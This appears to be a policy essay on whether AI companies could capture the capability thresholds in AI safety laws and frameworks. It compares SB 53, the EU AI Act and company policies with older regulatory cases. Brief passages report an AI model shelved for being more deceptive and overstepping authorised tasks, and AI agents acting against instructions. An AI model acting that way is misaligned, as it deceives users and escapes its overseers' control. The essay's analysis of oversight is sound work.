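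A company could set its biological threshold so high that only a model able to build a weapon entirely by itself would reach it. If the company publishes this threshold honestly and follows it, the law gives the attorney general no power to demand a lower one. A company that adopts a stricter threshold and then violates it can be fined, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Publicity creates pressure in the other direction, because a company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

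Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations separate from its voluntary commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate compliance framework addresses SB 53. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

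Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must define tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain what level of risk they would accept and why, leave a safety margin, and give their framework to the European Commission's AI Office. The company chooses the tiers, but the AI Act separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an official who thinks a tier is too high can argue that the developer has failed in that duty. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission demand information, conduct its own evaluations of a model, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

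A bank needs approval before it uses its own risk model, but an AI developer may release its product without the Commission's approval of the tiers it has set for itself. Officials must find any problem with the tiers themselves, and the company holds much of the evidence they need.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a stronger law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

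### When companies held back their own models

Developers have sometimes held back a model that fell short of their own standards. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

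This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product's release, but weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because OpenAI held the model back for its behaviour rather than its capabilities. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The interests of the company and the public diverge more when a model serves customers well but could help one of them attack other people. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the product line was delayed only briefly.

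Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. According to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei may extend the delay if progress falls short. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

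The delay came less than three weeks after the announcement about the research threshold, but Anthropic's policy did not require it. It is therefore better evidence that the company was willing to wait than that the threshold could make it wait. The benefit may also be small, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

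Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had already paused training in late summer after AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. Those pauses were responses to incidents, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to prompt action before anything goes wrong. OpenAI has applied one of its highest thresholds in this way. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High" for hacking ability, but later announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical". Its framework requires safeguards at that level during development, before any release.

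Claude Opus 4 remains the clearest case of a published threshold changing a company's behaviour, because Anthropic accepted the burden of stricter safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Many companies have never promised to halt development at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting it in the policies of eight companies, including Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in 2026.

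### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

METR could calculate the factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded METR's access by giving six of its employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

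METR's right to publish has also improved. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review altogether, though it removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the findings of the six METR employees, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

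METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind Anthropic's announcement five days later. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

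Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models past the research threshold and its public version omits information important for judging the risk. Otherwise, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request one. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged it to request one next time. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

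OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters as much as the right to publish because it limits which tests the assessors can see and report on.

All this access depends on the companies' consent. An evaluator that publishes a harsh review risks losing its access, even if it needs no money from the company. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that an evaluator can take that risk and still be invited back.

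The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026, should bring outside scrutiny to more developers. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

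## Does the history carry over to AI?

An argument from the older cases to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulatory boundaries drifted toward firms' interests where the firms held the data, the harm came slowly or fell thinly on many people, and nobody had scheduled a review.
2. The capability thresholds for advanced AI share these features.
3. AI companies are therefore likely to capture those thresholds.

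Both premises are only partly true. The argument gives good reason to watch AI thresholds closely, but it can't show how likely capture is.

### Which older cases fit

| Boundary | Did firms hold the main data? | Was the harm slow or thinly spread? | Had anyone scheduled a review? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chemicals, US | Yes, where data existed | Yes | Not until 2016 | EPA restricted five in over thirty years |
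| Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | Yes | Mostly | No, apart from one review of FDA's own list | Firms cleared an estimated 1,000 without telling FDA |
| Dietary supplements | Yes | Mostly | No | Products grew from about 4,000 to over 50,000 |
| Banks' own risk models | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Weak banks gave low estimates, and a floor followed |
| Drugs approved 1938–62 | Largely | Yes | Yes | About a third had failed or still awaited a decision in 1984 |
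| Broadband category | Partly | Yes | No | Moved back and forth |
| Bank size threshold | No | No | No | Rose from $50 billion to $250 billion, with some discretion below |
| Swap-dealer threshold | Not by 2018 | Mixed | Yes | Stayed at $8 billion instead of falling to $3 billion |

Chemicals, food ingredients and supplements fit the historical premise well, as do the banks' risk models before regulators intervened. The drug review supports the premise by contrast. Drug makers also held much of the evidence, and a useless medicine does little visible harm, but Congress had ordered a review and many products failed it.

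The size thresholds for banks and swaps don't fit this pattern. Anyone could look up a bank's total assets, and the CFTC had trading data and a date when the swap threshold was due to fall, yet both thresholds ended up close to where the industry wanted them. A scheduled review offers no protection if the agency can cancel the result. Broadband is a different kind of exception. It had some of the features, but large companies wanted opposite things, and the boundary never moved steadily in one direction.

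"Drift" is also misleading for some of the cases that fit. Congress made the exemptions for old chemicals and common foods broad from the start, and they stayed that way as problems accumulated. These cases show that a boundary can remain too generous for decades, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires deliberate and effective action by the industry. The evidence of such action is strongest for the bank size threshold, pharmacy compounding and AT&T's 1968 tariffs, and of these only the AT&T case fits the pattern closely.

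Historians favour cases that went wrong, so their sample can also make these three features look more dangerous than they are. Suppose that 100 boundaries have all three features and 20 of them drift, while another 100 lack the features and 5 of them drift. Only 20 percent of the boundaries with the features drifted, but someone who studied just the 25 that drifted would find the features in 80 percent of them, and could easily conclude that a boundary with these features will probably drift.

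Lobbying was often only one of several causes. EPA's dispute with the White House budget office helped defeat its asbestos ban, and senior Fed officials had questioned the $50 billion bank threshold before Congress raised it. Some boundaries that favored firms were also justified, such as letting food makers use vinegar without FDA's approval.

### How far AI thresholds share the features

AI companies hold most of the data, and outsiders see little of it without a company's consent, as the redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic showed.

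The harms are less alike. Asbestos kills people one at a time, decades after they breathe it in, whereas a weapon built with a model's help could kill many people at once, and everyone would know. In this respect, a capability threshold for weapons resembles the rules that protect against bank runs. Until a disaster happens, there are no victims to demand stricter rules, and a company can point to its clean record even though that is little evidence that the existing rules are strict enough.

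Other AI harms do build up slowly, and two of them already get less weight than before, persuasion in OpenAI's framework and large-scale discrimination in the EU Code of Practice. We would expect this from the argument from history, but the Code and Google's framework both cover manipulation.

Companies revise their thresholds every few months, far more often than Congress revisited the chemicals law, but each company reviews its own thresholds. California's annual review and the European Commission's power to adjust its compute threshold apply to the definitions in the laws, not to the thresholds companies write.

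The word "capture" also doesn't fit a threshold that a company wrote for itself, because the company hasn't turned any regulator away from the public interest. Capture becomes possible when a law gives the company's threshold legal force, as California's does, or when officials copy it into a rule.

### What researchers on AI capture have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Interviewees named these channels most often:

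| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Selective release of information | 9 |

Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information, which was Wagner's main concern. Agenda-setting matters most for capability thresholds. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were setting the agenda for regulation. California's law, passed the next year, did build on the companies' own frameworks.

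Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one of them said that AI developers were not seeking protection from competition because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since some developers now earn far more than the $500 million threshold for California's stricter duties.

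The sample was not random, and nobody in it then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, but they are weak evidence of how much it changed any policy. Interviewees also suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on what counts as a captured rule. Wei and colleagues warn against reading the results as a prediction.

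In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the tactics of AI companies and friendly governments into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection compiled by experts, and 75 from Reuters coverage around major policy events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

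Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3 percent of those from Reuters. For people moving between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. The choice of cases can therefore change the measured frequency more than tenfold, which is a good reason to be careful with the older histories too.

Many of the 27 mechanisms also fall well short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. They include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining about unfair rules and breaking copyright law, none of which moves a regulatory boundary by itself. The mechanisms were also hard to apply consistently. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, though they then settled their differences through discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure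 the extent or causes of capture. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their article counts alone can't justify.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research can itself help a company avoid regulation. Its best example is the immaturity of tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI called such tests "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help improve them. The next year, during the debate over California's SB 1047, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Meanwhile, both companies relied on such tests in their voluntary frameworks and presented them there as rigorous.

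These positions can be consistent, because a company can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. But the slowness of legislation is a reason to let an agency set the tests, and Anthropic opposed a new state agency in the same debate.

Yew and Judge also describe a carve-out for open-source software. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude such software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although critics dispute the label. Looser use of the term may extend the exemption to more products.

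These examples show how safety work could serve a company's interest in lighter regulation. They don't show that officials regulated less because of that work, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures are ineffective.

### Is capture a reason to oppose safety rules?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues for caution because AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which Metcalf means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point with an old story about alcohol laws. Baptists supported bans on Sunday sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. The institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. Dickinson goes further and would leave AI mainly to general law, such as liability for harm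 and the law against fraud.

But the risk of capture is a reason to have no rule only if the capture would be strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense, meaning that the rule would be worse than none. A licensing system whose requirements only three companies could meet might be worse than none. A disclosure law with thresholds set too high probably would not be, because repealing it would leave the public with even less information.

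Companies can also lobby against having any rule, and many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that outcome. Accusations of capture can serve the same purpose, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors that warn of capture while standing to gain from weaker regulation. This doesn't refute Metcalf or Dickinson, but warnings about capture need as much scrutiny as requests for rules.

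General law works mostly after the harm is done, when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges. That is adequate when a chatbot defames someone, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic its model helped cause.

### Where AI differs from the older industries

AI companies disagree in public, as they did over SB 1047, and some ask for binding rules. Such disagreement lowers the risk of capture because officials hear from well-informed companies on more than one side, as they did about broadband. Some risk remains. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors must do the same. Companies may also agree on the points that matter most to all of them, such as how hard it should be for a government to stop a release.

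AI changes so quickly that legislators and officials have to revise thresholds often, and every revision gives companies another chance to lobby. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many thresholds written before reasoning models arrived would have missed them, although they were plainly among the most advanced models. But rapid change also means that mistakes don't last as long. An exemption for old chemicals still mattered after forty years, whereas one for the AI models of 2025 will soon cover little that anyone uses.

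American export policy shows how quickly a regulatory boundary can disappear. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued rules on the spread of advanced chips and AI models, based largely on computing power. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials could drop the rules so easily because they had never defined the weapons risk the rules were meant to prevent, and so did not have to show that it had fallen. This is a good explanation of why the rules were fragile, but the presidency had also changed hands in those months, so the case is weak evidence of industry influence.

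Immature tests raise the risk because, when experts can't agree on whether a model gives significant help to someone building a weapon, a company can choose the convenient answer without saying anything false. Food companies have similar freedom when they decide what experts generally recognise as safe. However, an honest regulator would face the same uncertainty and might also hesitate to write a test into law.

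The concentration of expertise in a few companies mostly raises the risk as well. Regulators listen to people with data. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. AI companies can also withhold what they know. In the interviews by Wei and colleagues, one example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. University researchers could also supply this expertise, but many depend on companies for the computing power to study large models.

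Concentration makes the AI industry easier to watch. Ball points out that a government can follow frontier development without a huge increase in staff because so few firms do it. The FDA doesn't know how many companies have cleared their own food ingredients, but the main AI developers are well known, and an evaluator can place people inside each of them.

### When a government turns the boundary on a firm

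Officials can also use a flexible boundary to punish a company they dislike. Critics argue that the Pentagon has already done this to Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal category that depends heavily on officials' judgment.

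The two court rulings conflict. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

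The government reasonably argues that an army can't depend on software its supplier might change or restrict in the middle of an operation, and a buyer is free to refuse a seller's conditions. But the Pentagon could have acted on that concern by buying from someone else. The reasoning could also apply to almost every supplier, because any developer that keeps updating its models has some ability to influence them. Officials are then free to choose which supplier to apply it to.

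The same danger exists in AI safety rules. The European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, which helps it catch efficient but dangerous ones, but a hostile government with that power could single out a company for its politics. A fixed threshold applies equally to the president's friends and enemies, at least until someone changes it. Dickinson values general law for this reason, and lists both biased enforcement and capture among the drawbacks of laws written for a particular technology.

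Companies have an interest in stressing the risk of abuse. Anthropic cited it when it defended the narrow power to block models in its draft federal bill. The Pentagon dispute makes the fear credible, but it doesn't show that the power had to be so narrow. Court review within days or a duty to publish reasons would also limit abuse.

A company with friends in office might even ask them to use a vague rule against its competitor. That would be the kind of capture Stigler described, carried out through government abuse of power. A rule that only made it harder for companies to escape regulation would not prevent it.

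## Ways of setting boundaries that resist capture

A good process for setting boundaries has to withstand both companies that want to escape a rule and officials who want to use it against someone. Lawmakers have tried making boundaries hard to redraw, changing who judges the evidence, and letting people outside the industry be heard. Most of these methods have been used in older fields long enough to show how firms get around them.

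### A threshold that moves by formula

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large merger and then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. When Congress created this system in 1976, it exempted deals below roughly $10 million to $15 million. It raised the main threshold to $50 million in 2001 and ordered later adjustments to track gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) puts it at $133.9 million. The commission only calculates the adjustment, so nobody gains by lobbying it over the number.

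Indexing keeps a threshold up to date but doesn't correct one that was set at the wrong level. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that after the 2001 increase, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives funeral homes as an example of a small, local industry where such mergers matter. A $30 million deal is tiny nationally but can leave a town with one owner of funeral homes. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that exempt mergers of dialysis clinics reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths.

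American output in dollars grew more than fivefold between 1976 and 2000, so a $10 million threshold indexed to it from the start would have passed $50 million at about the time Congress raised the threshold to that amount. A gradual rise would have made the harm harder to see, because Wollmann needed the sudden jump to measure it.

Firms also adjust their deals to the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) summarises a study by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart of American deals from 2001 to 2019. An unusually large number were worth slightly less than the threshold, and this cluster moved with the threshold every year. Hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, showed no such cluster. Buyers kept the price down partly by offering the seller's managers jobs, or by making some of the payment depend on later results,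 which leaves room for judgment in valuing the deal. When direct competitors merged this way, the share prices of other firms in the industry rose, which is consistent with investors expecting less competition.

Under an anti-avoidance rule, officials disregard any device whose purpose is to escape notification. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes how Beazer, a British construction company, bought $14.8 million of shares in an American target when the notification threshold was $15 million, and then bought more through a partnership set up for the purpose. Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty. But the law firm argues that merely pricing a deal below the threshold is lawful.

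In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller rival, and hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers. The price was more than a hundred times the threshold for reporting a merger. A formula sets that threshold, but it doesn't determine which deals the threshold applies to. The FTC does not count a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of staff as an acquisition, so the companies filed nothing. Two senators asked whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid review. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks the anti-avoidance rule doesn't apply to the deal, since Groq still operates and can license its technology to others.

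In AI laws, indexing would best suit monetary thresholds. California could tie its $500 million revenue threshold to prices or output. A compute threshold has no obvious index, because the largest training runs keep growing while the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP is indexed to the largest runs, which grow fourfold a year. In two years the threshold will be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for the ability halves every eight months, it will by then be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

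In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a risk score that partly has this problem. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and reach, both measured relative to the leading systems of the day. A model's score could therefore fall as rivals overtook it, even though the model had become no safer. Mehta also proposes tightening controls immediately when a model shows a dangerous ability specified in advance, which would limit the harm from a falling score.

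### Covered unless the company proves otherwise

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms stand between businesses and their customers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- it had at least €7.5 billion of EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one;
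- it offers the same platform service in at least three EU countries;
- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, for three years running.

The company must report itself within two months. It may argue that it is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds. It did this in April 2024 for Apple's iPad operating system, which had slightly too few users to meet them.

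ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to test the presumption in court. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance pointed out that its European revenue was below €7.5 billion and said that its market value came mainly from China. It also described itself as a challenger to established platforms, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) rejected its case. ByteDance needed to meet only the revenue threshold or the market value threshold, not both. A company must also show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, rather than just raise doubts.

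ByteDance appealed. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court, Advocate General Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and does not bind the judges. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that the Act reverses the normal practice of competition law, in which the authority usually has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. The reversed burden does put a company that the numbers describe badly at a real disadvantage, but it also stopped ByteDance from tying up the Commission with arguments about its business model.

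Other companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate some of their services. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services* reproduces the Commission's February 2024 announcement that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service were not gatekeepers, although all four met the numerical thresholds. Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* explains that a company must first obtain an investigation and then win it. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) cleared two more Apple services only ten weeks after Apple had reported them.

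These exemptions look less like favours because competitors can contest them in court. Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued over the exemption for Microsoft's Edge. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026) held that Opera had the right to sue, but ruled against it on the merits. Relatively few people used Edge, and Microsoft did not fully control it because it runs on an engine called Blink. Verizon's competitors got no such hearing in 2007 because the FCC had given no reasons that a court could review.

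Companies have also disputed what to count. Apple makes several versions of its App Store for different devices, and some might not have met the user threshold if the Commission had counted them separately. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the court upheld the Commission's decision to treat them as one service. Meta won an annulment of Facebook Marketplace's designation, but the Commission had dropped that designation a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

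The EU's AI Act combines a presumption at 10^25 FLOP with a power to designate models below that threshold. American states have no such power. To create it, a state would need both an agency with technical staff and a written description of what makes a model dangerous, comparable to the "important gateway" test for platforms. Tests of dangerous abilities are so immature that the burden of proof would decide many disputes. A developer that can't show its model is harmless stays covered under a presumption, but escapes coverage if the agency has to prove danger.

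### Designation case by case

When the United States tried to supervise large financial companies that are not banks, it left the burden of proof with regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. The council can place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the whole financial system. It used numerical criteria to choose which companies to examine, but had to justify supervision for each company individually.

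In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated MetLife, an insurer with about $900 billion in assets, as systemically important. The law at that time automatically covered any bank holding company with at least $50 billion. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation. The council had promised in its own guidance to assess how likely a company was to get into distress, but it had assumed that MetLife would. It had also refused to weigh what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018.

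By October 2018 the council had released the three other companies it had designated, AIG, Prudential and GE Capital. GE Capital earned its release by selling more than half of its assets, the kind of change the law was supposed to encourage. Since then the rules for designating companies have changed with the presidency. Mehta notes that the council revised them in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that revision.

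Collyer's ruling is weak evidence of capture, because the council had broken its own guidance. Companies need some protection against arbitrary designation, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. But 15 months passed between MetLife's designation and the ruling, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that time. An agency that designated models one by one could win every case, but only after the model at issue had been replaced.

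### Who judges the evidence

Experts usually choose the numbers that lawmakers adopt, and companies can influence those numbers by supplying the evidence or the experts. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional society despite its name, recommends limits on chemicals in workplace air. In 1971 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, turned about 400 of these limits into law. The limits define what firms must do rather than which firms are regulated, but the society's committee sets them in much the same way that another committee might set a threshold for regulation.

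For *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem searched the committee's files and found that unpublished company communications had been important in setting limits for 104 substances and were the only basis for 15. They asked for copies but could not get most of them. Employees of Dow and DuPont, officially listed as consultants, had led the work on limits for their employers' chemicals.

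That proves access and motive, but not that the limits were too lax. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, came closer to showing this by checking the limits against the worker studies the committee had cited. The limits corresponded poorly with how many workers had fallen ill, but closely with the exposures measured in the studies. They inferred that the committee had chosen levels it thought industry could achieve. OSHA tried to tighten or add 376 limits in 1989, but a court struck them all down in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one separately. Many of the 1971 limits are still law.

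The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has stricter rules. It classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Scientists with a significant conflict of interest cannot vote on a classification. If their knowledge is valuable, they may attend as "invited specialists" and answer questions, but they do not draft the text that interprets the cancer data. Companies can send observers. The working groups rely only on publicly available evidence, so outsiders can check it in a way that Castleman and Ziem could not.

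The rule on public evidence can exclude relevant data. In 2015 the agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Two years later, Reuters reported that the working group's chairman had known of unpublished data from a large study of farm workers that showed no link to cancer, but the rules excluded the data. The European Food Safety Authority, which also used companies' unpublished studies, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Conflicts of interest can also come from a manufacturer's opponents. One invited specialist later took paid work from lawyers who were suing Monsanto, which made glyphosate. The agency's rules make its reasoning easier to check, but nobody has measured how often they change a classification.

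A body that set capability thresholds for AI could not limit itself to public evidence, because companies keep most of the important results private. It could still copy the separation between explaining and voting, so that company staff present their tests and outsiders decide what the results mean. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a vetted group of independent researchers to maintain the EU's standards for testing AI models. The group would keep revising the standards, since rigid ones could do harm in such a young field. Recruiting would be difficult because so much of the expertise depends on the companies.

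### Industry experts in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but allows exemptions. Governments nominate uses to exempt, technical committees that include engineers from the affected industries assess them, and the member countries decide. Each exemption covers a fixed quantity for a fixed period, then ends unless a government asks again. In his history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the committees much of the credit for its success.

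Rich countries stopped most production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, at the start of 1996. A use was exempt only if it had no feasible substitute and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug, qualified. The exempt quantity was a percent or two of what rich countries had once used, and it fell from thousands of tonnes a year to zero by 2016.

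Exemptions for methyl bromide, which farmers use to kill pests in soil, were much broader. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but a government could request an exemption if it judged that losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" and its growers had no feasible substitute. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. American strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016, and a few countries still requested small amounts in the 2020s.

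The looser test explains part of the difference, but the companies' interests may explain more. Large inhaler makers had developed and patented CFC-free versions, so some of the industry would profit when the exemption ended, while strawberry growers expected only higher costs. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), Brian Gareau blames the American government's protection of those growers. But there is also an innocent explanation. A substitute that works in one soil and climate may fail in another, so a committee can't easily declare the problem solved everywhere.

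Ending the exemption for CFC inhalers helped protect the ozone layer, but it also raised costs for patients. Jena and colleagues (2015) found that after the American ban, the average out-of-pocket cost of the most common type of inhaler rose from $13.60 to $25. Companies with patents on the new versions gained from the change, much as Stigler would have predicted.

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipping. This exemption has no quantity limit, needs no renewal, and now covers far more of the chemical than all the critical-use exemptions together. An AI law could avoid this problem by making its exemptions, such as the EU's for open-source models, lapse unless someone shows they are still needed. A panel of engineers from competing developers could help judge requests to renew exemptions if some of those developers would benefit from stricter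 rules, but it would be a poor judge of questions on which all developers want the same thing.

### Paying for a public advocate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more direct remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue the firm. An official who did the firm a favour would risk exposure. Critics replied that the firm might capture the group too, but Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role, so that a group that became lenient with the firm could lose its place.

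In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz examined whether programmes that represent consumers influence American insurance regulators. Texas has an independent state office, with its own lawyers and actuaries, that represents policyholders in disputes over prices and rules. The national association of state insurance regulators has a cheaper programme that pays for volunteer consumer representatives to attend its meetings, but these volunteers can't do as much as the Texas office's staff. Schwarcz found some evidence that such programmes influence regulators, though case studies can't establish what the regulators would have done otherwise.

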